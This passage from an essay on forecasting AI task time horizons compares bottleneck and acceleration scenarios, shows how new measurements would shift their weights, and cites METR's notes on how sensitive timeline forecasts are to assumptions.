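| 10th percentile | 1,050 hours | 130 hours | 220 hours |
| Median | 2,560 hours | 320 hours | 1,620 hours |
| 90th percentile | 6,200 hours | 780 hours | 5,250 hours |
| Chance of more than 2,000 hours (a working year) | 64% | 0.4% | 43% |

Allowing for a bottleneck cuts the forecast's 10th percentile almost fivefold but hardly moves the 90th. Averaging the two central forecasts on a logarithmic scale, with the same weights, would give 1,280 hours and hide this difference. Hendry and Clements (2002) note that combining forecasts can beat either one alone when one is biased upward and the other downward, but they find it unclear why anyone would build a systematically biased model. The reason here is that each scenario omits by design what the other assumes.

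New measurements should change the weights only gradually. After a year the two scenarios are 1.5 doublings apart. With the earlier standard deviation of 0.95, a single measurement exactly on the slower line is about 3.5 times as likely under the slower scenario as under the faster one, which raises the probability of a bottleneck from 33% to 63%. A measurement on the faster line lowers it to 13%. Sarma and colleagues advise choosing concrete triggers for reassessment in advance. Sensible triggers for this forecast would be the slow component accounting for more than half of all failures, or the shared input's growth rate falling by half.

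The two scenarios also leave out acceleration. In January 2026, a forecaster who mixed the 2019–2025 trend with a slowdown would have put most of the probability below the horizon that METR later measured. The shape of an acceleration is even harder to estimate than its probability. According to METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, changing one assumption about that shape in the AI Futures timelines model can move its forecast of when AI will automate coding from 2028 to 2050.
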